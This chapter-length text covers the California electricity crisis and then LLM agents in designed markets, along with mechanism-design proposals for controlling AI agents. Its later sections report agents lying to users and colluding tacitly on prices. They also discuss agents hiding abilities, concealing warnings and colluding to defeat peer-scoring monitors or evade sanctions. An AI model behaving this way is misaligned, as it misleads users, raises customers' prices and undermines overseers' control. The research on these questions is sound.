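Until 1998 three private companies sold about three-quarters of California's electricity. Each was a regulated monopoly in its own area and owned power stations as well as wires. Their prices were among the highest in the country, and industrial customers pressed for change. The state's utilities commission took Britain's reforms of 1990 as a model, and the legislature passed a restructuring law in 1996 (Joskow 2001, *California's Electricity Crisis*). The reformers assumed that power bought wholesale, in bulk from competing power stations, would be cheaper than power from the monopolies.

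Economists worked on the auctions. A new Power Exchange took bids to buy and sell electricity for each hour of the next day and set a single price at which supply equalled demand. Every successful seller received that price, even if it had asked for less. A separate body, the Independent System Operator, ran the grid and held a last-minute market to correct any shortage or surplus.

Committees of interested parties settled much of the rest. Some officials wanted a central pool like Britain's, others wanted buyers and sellers to make their own contracts, and the state combined pieces of both. Joskow calls the result "the most complicated set of wholesale electricity market institutions ever created on earth". Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) argues that splitting the exchange from the grid operator created needless coordination problems, and that reformers dismissed critics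 as Soviet-style planners.

Politics also fixed what happened on either side of the auctions:

- The law froze retail prices at their 1996 level for up to four years, with a 10 per cent cut for households and small businesses. The utilities were meant to use the gap between this price and the cheaper wholesale price to pay off old investments.
- The commission ordered the two largest utilities to sell at least half of their power stations that ran on fossil fuels and encouraged them to sell the rest. Five outside companies ended up with the gas-fired stations.
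- The utilities had to buy the power they still needed in the day-ahead and last-minute markets. When they asked in 1999 to protect themselves with long-term contracts, the commission first refused and then allowed very little.
- Companies were free to build new power stations, but the state did not speed up its slow approval process. The first new ones opened in the summer of 2001.

The state had expected most customers to switch to new retail suppliers. Customers accounting for only about 12 per cent of demand did, so the utilities had to buy power for nearly everybody else at the market price and resell it at a fixed price. Roth compares this market with the doctors' match and the spectrum auctions, and calls it an "unworkable hybrid" of design and regulation.

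### Why switching off a power station can pay

Electricity is very expensive to store, and customers who pay a fixed price have no reason to use less when the wholesale price rises. Even a fairly small seller can exploit this. Suppose the state needs 1,000 megawatts in a particular hour, whatever the price. A company called Delta owns two power stations of 100 megawatts each, which cost $40 per megawatt-hour to run. (An American home uses about one megawatt-hour a month.) Competitors can supply 750 megawatts for less than $50, another 100 at $50, and 100 more from an old station at $150.

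| In one hour | Delta runs both stations | Delta runs one |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour | $50 | $150 |
| Delta's profit | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Buyers pay | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Extra cost of producing the power | – | $6,000 |

When Delta switches off one station, the others can supply only 950 megawatts for $50 or less, so the old station has to run and its cost sets the price for everyone. Delta gives up $1,000 of profit on the idle station and earns $10,000 more on the other. It owns less than a fifth of the capacity and doesn't need an agreement with anyone. An owner of several television stations could get more money from the FCC in the same way.

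Long-term contracts remove most of this temptation. If Delta had already sold 180 of its 200 megawatts at $50 and then idled one station, it would have to buy 80 megawatts at $150 to fulfill its contracts. It would lose $7,000 in that hour instead of making $2,000. By restricting such contracts, the commission exposed the utilities to high prices and gave sellers more reason to raise them.

### Gaps between the markets

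Traders could also profit from differences between California's markets. In an example from Joskow, a new retail supplier has promised a customer power at $60 and bought it in advance for $58. When the wholesale price reaches $120, the supplier can send the customer back to the utility, pay $5 in compensation and resell the power for a profit of $57 instead of $2. The utility then has to buy power for that customer at $120.

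The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power, created another gap in December 2000 when it required sellers who charged more than $150 to show that their costs justified the price. A generator could sell to a trader at a high price, and the trader could then report that price as its cost.

In a well-functioning market, traders remove any predictable difference between day-ahead and last-minute prices by buying where the price is lower and selling where it is higher. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2006) found in *Inefficiencies and Market Power in Financial Arbitrage* that such differences persisted in California, mainly because firms were unsure whether regulators would penalise them for such trading.

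### The collapse

For two years, wholesale prices stayed reasonably close to the $25 to $30 that officials had forecast. Then, in 2000, natural gas became more expensive, and the price of pollution permits in the Los Angeles area rose nearly tenfold. That same year, hot weather raised demand across the West, and low water in the Northwest left less hydroelectric power for California to import. The average price on the Power Exchange rose from $47 in May to $120 in June and $166 in August.

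San Diego's utility had already left the retail price freeze, so its customers paid the higher prices directly. They protested until the legislature capped their prices too. The two larger utilities begged the commission to let them charge more, and it refused. By mid-December they were paying almost $400 for power that they resold for $65, and by the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day.

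Both utilities became insolvent in January 2001, and sellers stopped supplying them for fear of not being paid. The Power Exchange stopped trading on 31 January. There were rolling blackouts, and the state began buying power itself to limit them. It spent about $8 billion by May and signed long-term contracts reportedly worth another $50 billion. Prices fell sharply in June, when gas was cheaper, power stations had returned to service, customers were using less and FERC was extending price limits across the West. With so many changes at once, it is hard to say how much each one helped.

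### Costs, rents and market power

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak investigated why the bill had risen so much. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they calculated the running cost of each gas-fired station from its fuel efficiency and the prices of gas and pollution permits. They then simulated each hour 100 times, with random breakdowns, to find which stations would have run if no owner had tried to influence the price. They took the running cost of the most expensive station needed as the competitive price and compared it with the actual price.

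This let them divide the bill into three parts. Production costs are what the power would have cost to make in a competitive market. Competitive rents are the profits that cheap power stations make even without manipulation, because they receive the same price as the most expensive station needed. They attribute the remainder, which buyers paid above the competitive price, to market power.

| June to October, $ billion | 1999 | 2000 | Increase | Share of increase |
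|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | 0.95 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 21% |
| Competitive rents | 0.71 | 2.10 | 1.39 | 20% |
| Market power | 0.38 | 4.45 | 4.07 | 59% |
| Total | 2.04 | 8.98 | 6.94 | 100% |

Buyers would therefore have paid much more even under perfect competition. Most of the $4.45 billion was a transfer from buyers to sellers, as in the Delta example. Only about $0.35 billion went on running expensive stations in place of cheaper ones.

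Sellers had hardly more power over the price in 2000 than before at the same level of demand on their stations, but that demand was high much more often. Between late summer 1999 and late summer 2000, average imports fell from 6,764 to 3,627 megawatts, and the average output needed from fossil-fuel stations inside California rose from 5,690 to 10,007 megawatts. Sellers had been able to push up the price at times of high demand from the start, but plentiful imports had limited the effect.

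The method includes a check for missing costs. If the researchers had left out an important cost, prices would have looked too high all year, but the gap between actual and competitive prices was close to zero in the two periods from December to April, when power was plentiful. However, the figure for market power includes anything else that raised prices above the competitive level, such as confusion or faulty rules. All three researchers held positions in the bodies that ran or monitored the market, which gave them detailed knowledge of it but also some stake in how people explained its failure.

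### Rival explanations

Scott Harvey and William Hogan argued that genuine outages and the difficulty of planning could explain much of what looked like withholding. Owners had to decide, hours before they knew the price, whether to start a power station, and some stations had annual limits on the pollution they could emit. Joskow and Kahn (2001) reported these objections in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* and tried to answer them.

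If owners had simply been bad at predicting prices, they should often have started stations that then lost money. Joskow and Kahn found one such case in their sample for June 2000, or 1 in 660. They also revised their estimates to allow for several of the objections, and still found that actual prices exceeded competitive ones:

| 2000 | Actual price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| May | $61 | $59 |
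| June | $167 | $77 |
| July | $118 | $60 |
| August | $180 | $81 |
| September | $126 | $83 |

Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had paid these prices, funded their work. Their most persuasive evidence is a comparison of Duke Energy with three other large owners of power stations in southern California, which does not depend on simulated prices. Duke appeared to have sold about 90 per cent of its potential output in advance, and it ran its stations there more than the others did and reported fewer breakdowns. One would expect this if contracts changed the incentive to withhold, although Duke was only one company and may have differed in other ways.

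An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a more general objection to such studies. A power station that runs only at peak demand has to charge more than its fuel costs, or nobody would build it. A high price may therefore reflect scarcity rather than market power. Borenstein and his co-authors partly allowed for this by setting the competitive price at the legal maximum whenever their simulated stations could not meet demand.

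The dispute over outages was never fully settled. At times between November 2000 and May 2001, about 35 per cent of the capacity on the grid operator's network was out of service, roughly double the usual rate. Plant owners said they had worn out their stations over the summer. FERC checked several stations, often by telephone, and found no evidence of strategic shutdowns, but Joskow notes that Congress's investigators criticised the quality of the checks.

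FERC's staff later found, in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), that the energy company Enron and others had broken rules against gaming the market, and that one company's rapid trading at a single hub had raised gas prices throughout California. This complicates the 59 per cent estimate, because Borenstein and colleagues counted the price of gas as a production cost. Some of the 21 per cent may therefore reflect manipulation of the gas market.

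Even so, FERC staff concluded that the root causes were a shortage of supply and a "fatally flawed market design", without which manipulation would not have worked. Hogan (2019) also argues in *Electricity Market Design* that the design created the conditions for the crisis. This is compatible with a large role for market power, because the 59 per cent measures how much sellers gained from prices above the competitive level, while the FERC staff's conclusion concerns what allowed them to charge those prices.

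### Which conditions failed

The clearest failure was that buyers could not report their preferences. A factory might have shut down for an afternoon rather than pay $400 per megawatt-hour, but it paid a fixed retail price and so had no reason to. Some large customers had agreed to let their utility cut them off in emergencies in return for cheaper power. Apart from that, the auction's bids to buy came from utilities that had to buy a fixed amount for their customers. Participation was also lopsided, because the utilities had to buy in these markets but the power stations did not have to sell.

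Nobody had authority over the whole system. FERC regulated wholesale prices and the state commission regulated retail prices, and in 2000 each blamed the other for failing to act. The rules also kept changing. The grid operator asked FERC to approve about 30 major revisions in its first two years, and the limit on last-minute prices fell from $750 to $250 during the summer of 2000. The market depended on power stations in other states, which had their own customers to serve.

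FERC's staff did not recommend making companies give up their improper profits until 2003, more than two years after the Power Exchange closed. Meanwhile, the harm spread to people who had taken no part in the trading, including taxpayers and anyone caught in a blackout.

California's market was designed in haste, but so were the doctors' match and the spectrum auctions. Electricity's physical properties make a market harder to design, but they were not the whole problem. Joskow points out that similar reforms went better in other countries and in other parts of the United States. Wolak, in *Regulating Competition in Wholesale Electricity Supply*, reports that consumers in Britain and Australia are generally thought to have gained from the reforms there, but that large suppliers in those countries used market power too.

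California did meet one condition, which was measurement. Regulators had hourly records of what every power station produced, and independent economists on two monitoring committees studied the market. By 1999 the economists had found that sellers could push prices far above cost when demand was high. The state commission could have responded by letting the utilities sign long-term contracts or changing retail prices. It announced a retail increase of about 40 per cent in March 2001, two months after the utilities had run out of money.

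## How AI agents behave in designed markets

Roth, Milgrom and the other designers wrote rules for people, or for companies run by people. Software increasingly bargains and sets prices on their behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as bidding or negotiating, rather than only answering questions. Most agents in recent market experiments run on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language.

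Mechanism design assumes that participants work out what is best for them. People often don't, even under strategy-proof rules, so a rule might work better when AI agents act for them. It might work worse if the agents misunderstand the rule or their users, or are better than people at exploiting the rule's weaknesses.

### Central rules and free negotiation

The doctors' market needed a clearinghouse partly because offers and refusals took too long. Agents can exchange messages in seconds, so they might be able to match without one. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared markets with and without a central rule. In each market, five agents looked for places with five others, as job seekers with companies, pupils with high schools or parents with nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each knew everyone's preferences,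 which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible.

In some markets the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds of messages. In the others, each applicant submitted a ranking and a central rule then determined the outcome. The researchers ran every combination of rule, story, model and preferences 100 times.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 of the 100 trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with partners drawn at random each round, they reached one in at most 60 trials. They did better when applicants could choose whom to contact, reaching a stable matching in 99 or 100 trials in three settings but in fewer than 70 in most. The comparison slightly favors the central rules, because those markets applied the receiving side's priorities automatically, as a real clearinghouse does, while free negotiation needed sensible decisions from agents on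 both sides.

### When agents report honestly

Hoshino and colleagues tested five central rules, including deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and the old Boston rule. In a fourth, applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets the best place left on their list.

The fifth is an adjusted form of deferred acceptance. It removes applications like pupil 3's in the school example, which gained her nothing but kept two others out of their first choices. It then runs the procedure again. This makes the result efficient for applicants, but the rule is no longer strategy-proof.

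| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | People who reported honestly | Agents that reported honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

The first two rows give the most reliable comparison between agents and people, because the agents received the same instructions and preferences as the human subjects of an earlier experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. Those subjects were more honest under the adjusted rule than under the ordinary one, although only the ordinary rule makes honesty safe. The agents were more honest than the human subjects under both rules and, as theory predicts, were more honest under the ordinary rule than under the adjusted one. Under the Boston rule,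 agents often misreported their preferences, and those that did usually got a place at least as good as they would have got by being honest, whereas misreporting under the adjusted rule often got them a worse one.

Top trading cycles did not fit this pattern. Agents running on Gemini were generally less honest under it than under the adjusted rule, which isn't strategy-proof, while agents running on GPT-5.2 were generally more honest. False rankings also undermined the rule's main advantage, efficiency, and in some versions of the job market fewer than half of the matchings were efficient. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the procedure is too complicated for these models, but could not tell whether the agents misunderstood it or tried to be too clever. Agents also reported honestly somewhat less often as job seekers than as pupils or parents, although the markets were formally identical.

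The agents' written reasoning sometimes named a mechanism or its best strategy, although the instructions deliberately left both out. Some of their honesty may come from economics texts in their training data, and might not carry over to a rule that nobody has written about. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because economists have written a great deal about top trading cycles. The markets were also tiny, and GPT-5.2 ran with its extra reasoning mode off, so newer models may understand the harder rules better.

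### What agents know about their users

Each agent in those markets started with a complete list of its preferences, whereas a real user has to explain what they want and usually leaves things out.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees traded their own belongings through AI agents for a week in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult its employee once trading began. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

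The employees were mostly satisfied. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with the two ends standing for a deal that cheated one side or the other. The average was close to the midpoint of 4, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers trading with colleagues, using money the company had given them. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another made up a house move to excuse a late reply while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

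Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's guess at that ranking put 61 per cent of pairs in the same order.

The typical agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is not far above chance. The agents traded well with what they knew. The market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users, and better bargaining could not have made up for that.

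### Stronger and weaker agents

Project Deal also included an experiment that the employees did not know about. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, differences in results should reflect the model and not the employee's goods or instructions.

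Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Between the same buyer and seller, one broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating deals by Opus at 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku at 4.06. After trading ended, they saw what they would have bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may not realise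 they are losing out. The employees may instead have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

Instructions did not close the gap between models. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but after accounting for their higher asking prices, this had no detectable effect on how much they sold or what they paid. In Project Swap, the researchers repeated every session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

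### How much agents should know about each other

A buyer's agent needs its user's maximum price, but a seller's agent with access to that figure could hold out for it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a market reveals such information. They told agents to maximise their own gains and gave them either no information about the others, a ranking, or exact values. They tested ten models, usually using the same model for every agent in a market.

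In one game, two agents with different stocks of two goods negotiated a swap. In another, three buyers submitted bids and three sellers submitted asking prices in an auction, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, until a bid fell below the asking price it was paired with. Each earlier pair traded at the price halfway between its bid and its asking price.

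This table shows the gains that agents achieved, as a share of the largest possible total:

| Game | Model | Agents know rankings | Agents know exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swap | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swap | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
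| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction losses came from more aggressive bids and asking prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might cautiously bid 80 and the seller ask for 60, and they trade at 70. If both know both figures, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller ask for 95, since each price would still leave the other side a gain of 5. They then miss a trade with a combined gain of 60. With exact values, sellers running on every model set higher markups over their costs.

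Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information can make some lost trades unavoidable, but trades can also be lost when the information is public. In this example, any price between 40 and 100 is a Nash equilibrium if both sides name it, and the rules don't specify which one to choose. If each agent names the price it likes best, the seller will ask for more than the buyer offers and they won't trade.

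In the swaps, knowing exact values helped agents find better trades, but it also helped them make counteroffers that gave them a larger share of a smaller total. GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many of these counteroffers when it knew exact values, in markets where the second agent had the better chance to profit from them. The second agent's gain in those markets rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of goods from two to ten, good trades became harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

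A third game had a buyer and a seller bargain over a single item. Every possible deal then creates the same total gain, so the researchers scored both agreement and balance. For a price *p*, a buyer's value *v* and a seller's cost *c*, the score is

*W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²*

and a failure to agree scores 0. If the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's cost is 60, a price of 80 scores 1 and a price of 98 scores only 0.19. With six messages, agents running on Grok 4.7 agreed 80 per cent of the time when they knew only that a profitable deal existed, and every time when they knew exact values. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers who made the first offer took 98.7 per cent of the gain, while those who had to respond got 17.4 per cent. Exact values improved the overall score for seven of the ten models, so a market organiser could not choose a disclosure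 rule without knowing which models would take part.

One solution is to give the exact values only to a mediator. In another version of the swaps, a mediator proposed trades that maximised the total gain, and either agent could refuse. With full information, mediated trading came close to the best possible result in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with less information. The setup resembles the trusted mediator of the revelation principle, but it avoids the hard problem of getting agents to report their values truthfully, because the experimenters supplied the true values.

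In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four of their environments, the group again did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget, and failed food orders became less common when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

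Erdogan and colleagues used simple markets, chosen to bring out particular effects, in which agents knew exactly what everything was worth to them. The auction result is the most solid because it also held when agents in the same market ran on different models. In all six combinations of models they tried, exact values reduced the gains by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

### High prices without an agreement

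Agents that push too hard for a better price lose trades. Sellers' agents can also compete too little. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $1. Each week, 100 customers will pay up to $2 for it and buy from the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $2, they split the customers and each makes a $50 profit. A shop that cuts its price to $1.95 makes $95 that week, but if the other then cuts its price to $1, neither makes a profit afterwards. Two shops that care about future profits may therefore both keep charging $2 without speaking to each other.

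Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language model agents set prices for competing firms over many periods. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, and its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or tell the agent that its rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

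A small change in the wording of the agent's instructions had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price could sell more. Prices were too high under both, but under the first, profits came close to what a single monopolist would have earned.

To find out why, the researchers read the agents' written reasoning, which often mentioned the danger of a price war. They then rewound some runs and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had before. Because everything else in the run was the same, this is stronger evidence than the correlation that the reasoning affected prices. The August 2026 version of the study reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

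Other experiments show that the effect depends on how a company sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a market like that of the two shops, where most ordinary learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every period still kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When an agent of each kind competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both ended up charging more than cost.

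*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of patient agents, which valued future profit, raised prices by 22 per cent with the model DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened the effect, though a difference in model size alone did not. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the patient ones priced about as low as short-sighted ones.

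High prices are therefore not inevitable, but a company has little reason to add an instruction that lowers its profits. A regulator could not rely on reading the instructions either, because the ones Fish and colleagues used looked harmless. Bichler and colleagues argue that an audit must also cover what information an agent sees and how often it sets prices. All these results come from simulated markets, mostly with two sellers, but Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

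### Good rules with imperfect agents

An agent can follow a rule's incentives perfectly and still serve its user badly. Under deferred acceptance, an agent that has misunderstood its user will submit the wrong ranking in good faith, much like the New York families who knew too little about the schools. A central rule makes this mistake easier to catch, because a user can check one list before the agent submits it but can't follow a week of haggling.

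When agents do follow incentives, the quality of the result depends on the incentives. The ability that led them to report honestly under deferred acceptance also led them to lie profitably under the Boston rule and to keep prices high in the pricing experiments. A designer who counts on participants missing a loophole should expect agents to find it more often than people do. The doctors' match, for instance, is hard to manipulate partly because applicants know so little about each other's rankings, and a company whose agents advised thousands of them might know much more. These experiments used fixed models, whereas competition in a real market could change which kinds of agents stay in the market.

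The more a market's rules reward skill, the more unfair unequal agents can make it. Haggling rewards skill. In a strategy-proof procedure, an agent can't do better than to submit its user's true ranking, so a weak agent can do as well as a strong one. However, none of these experiments put strong agents against weak ones under such a procedure. The results for top trading cycles suggest that some models would misreport anyway, and a stronger model might also be better at finding out what its user wants.

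Users with weak agents may also not complain. Students' suspicions led to the redesign of the doctors' match, and unhappy parents helped to end San Francisco's school assignment system. If people can't tell that their agent got them a bad deal, market organisers will have to look for the losers, for example by rerunning the same trades with different agents, as Anthropic did.

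## Proposals to align populations of AI agents by designing their rules

Most work on AI alignment aims at intent alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. Society-level alignment is the broader goal of making the joint effect of many AI systems and the institutions around them serve people. In the pricing experiments, the agents followed their instructions, and customers still paid too much. Several researchers now propose writing rules for whole populations of agents. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of the field, lists mechanisms for algorithms and language models among its newest branches.

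### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

An auctioneer doesn't know how much a bidder would pay, but knows that the bidder can only submit bids. The user of an AI agent may not know the agent's preferences or what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to such agents. In its framework, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can get. An agent has preferences in this sense if its choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as if the agent were maximising something, whether or not it has feelings or inner goals.

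An agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A model that can break into a computer can act as if it couldn't, but a model that can't has no way to show that it can. This asymmetry helps the designer. Suppose an agent is either careful or reckless, and the designer wants to give careful agents broad permissions and reckless ones narrow permissions. The agents value these as follows:

| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
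|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 6 | 3 |
| Reckless agent | 10 | 2 |

A reckless agent gains 8 by passing for careful, so the designer has to pay it at least 8 to admit it is reckless. But a careful agent loses only 3 by accepting the narrow permissions given to reckless agents, so it would claim to be reckless and collect the payment too. If each type can imitate the other, no payment separates them. If the reckless agent is more capable and can prove it with a task that the careful one can't do, the designer can pay 8 for that proof without tempting the careful agent.

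Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version. In the simplest case, where agents learn nothing new after reporting, rewards can secure the designer's plan exactly when no loop of types has a negative total. In a loop, each type can imitate the next, and the last can imitate the first. The total is the sum of what each type would lose by accepting the treatment meant for the next. The loop in the example has a total of 3 − 8 = −5, and the proof of ability removes this loop by preventing one type from imitating the next.

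The designer needs agents to obey as well as report honestly, because an AI agent acts after it reports and may learn new facts in between. An agent might deviate twice, by pretending to be weak and then using the strength it hid.

Their revelation principle extends the standard one to cover both requirements. The designer need only consider mechanisms in which the agent reports its type and receives a plan for what to do depending on what it later learns. The plan contains only actions that the reported type can carry out, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the plan. The proof reuses the mediator argument but also requires that an agent able to pass for a second type can pass for any type that the second type can pass for. The report can be a statement, an action that the agent submits for approval, or the record it builds up during a trial period.

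### Agents that check one another

With several agents, the designer can use what each one knows about the others. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two agents decide whether to install a software update that is equally likely to be safe or harmful. If it is safe, both see a clean scan. If it is harmful, one of them, chosen at random, sees a warning. People want both agents to install a safe update and neither to install a harmful one. Each agent always prefers to install, so one that sees a warning has a reason to conceal it.

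An agent with a warning knows that the other saw a clean scan. An agent with a clean scan thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too. The mechanism scores each report by how well the belief behind it predicts the other agent's report:

| | Other agent reports clean | Other agent reports a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports clean | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a warning | 1 | −1 |

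The mechanism also cancels any gain an agent gets from installing, and allows only the action that the two reports call for. Each agent then does better by being honest if the other is honest. An agent with a warning scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it, while an agent with a clean scan expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from a false warning.

The scores come from the formula

*Λ [2β(r) − Σβ²]*

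where *β* is the set of probabilities that go with the agent's report, *β(r)* is the probability it gave to what the others actually reported, and *Λ* is a scale that the designer can make as large as necessary (1 in the example). With at least two agents, such rewards can make any behaviour that the agents are capable of an equilibrium, as long as different types of an agent always hold different beliefs about the others.

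The result is this general because it relies on strong assumptions. The designer has to know exactly what each type believes about the other agents, but under the Wilson doctrine, mechanisms should not rely on such knowledge. Rewards must matter to the agents, have no upper limit and involve no loss to the designer. The designer must also be able to block forbidden actions completely and must follow the announced rules after receiving the agents' reports.

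Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. If one agent always reports a clean scan and the other always reports a warning, neither gains by changing alone, and nobody ever installs an update. Two agents that could bind each other to always report clean would get 7/9 each, compared with an average of 2/3 for honest agents, and would install every harmful update. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to later work. They cite an experiment on real language models in which Qiu and colleagues used peer scores to choose training examples and recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed.

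Another of their designs makes each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose two agents know how much stock a shop should order, but one prefers to order 3 too many and the other 3 too few. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between its order and the one it prefers. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. The rewards then amount to a penalty for disagreement. If the penalty is 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two orders, each order is 0.3 from the right number, and a larger penalty brings it closer.

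But if both agents prefer to order 3 too many, they agree on the wrong number and incur no penalty. The guarantee requires biases that pull in opposite directions along a curve the designer knows in advance. Two copies of the same model may well share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave less regular patterns of bias as an open problem.

### Sanctions and public rules

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) try to align agents without knowing what the agents believe or prefer. They argue that training cannot guarantee harmless goals, and that agents that behave well alone may still collude when they interact. They would therefore subtract a sanction from an agent's payoff whenever it breaks a rule. If the sanction exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, following the rule becomes an equilibrium.

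That version assumes that a sanction always follows an offence. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, add the probability *p* that the evidence triggers the sanction *S*:

*pS ≥ gain from breaking the rule*

If an agent gains 10 from an offence and the monitor catches one offence in five, the sanction must be at least 50 to offset the gain, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the agent gets better at hiding and the monitor catches only one in twenty, the sanction must be at least 200.

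Very large sanctions hurt honest agents when the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose it catches one offence in five but punishes honest agents one time in ten. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of punishment by only 0.1, so deterring an offence that gains an agent 10 requires a sanction of 100, and honest agents lose 10 on average.

Pierucci and colleagues split enforcement between two programs. The Oracle compares public records of the agents' behaviour with the rules, and the Controller imposes sanctions. A public file lists the rules, penalties and ways back to good standing, so agents and regulators can read them in advance. In one version, agents can move from active to warned, fined and suspended, and return by behaving well. A simpler version has only the active and suspended states, but it may punish a minor pricing anomaly as severely as systematic manipulation.

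They also argue that rules are easier to check than agents, because a population of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, while the designer has to check the rules only once, however many agents join. This is too optimistic, because the designer must check that the sanction exceeds the gain from cheating, and that gain can depend on who else is in the market. Their equilibrium argument also covers only an agent that breaks a rule alone. Members of a group may each gain more and help each other avoid detection, and both effects raise the sanction needed to deter them.

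### What a sanction means to a software agent

People often follow rules out of conscience, shame or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues assume that AI agents may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, so compliance has to depend entirely on formal sanctions. A fine deters an agent only if losing money interferes with what it is trying to do. Losing money interferes with the goal of an agent instructed to maximise profit, provided it counts the fine as lost profit, but it may not hinder an agent that only has to finish one task before its session ends.

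In a real market, the company or person running the agent would pay the fine. The incentive would then act on the operator, which could work well because the operator can give the agent new instructions or replace it. Suspension stops an agent from acting whether or not the agent has any reason to avoid it, but it fails if the agent can come back under another name. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which makes sanctions harder to enforce. Törnberg therefore proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible and keeping records of which model did what.

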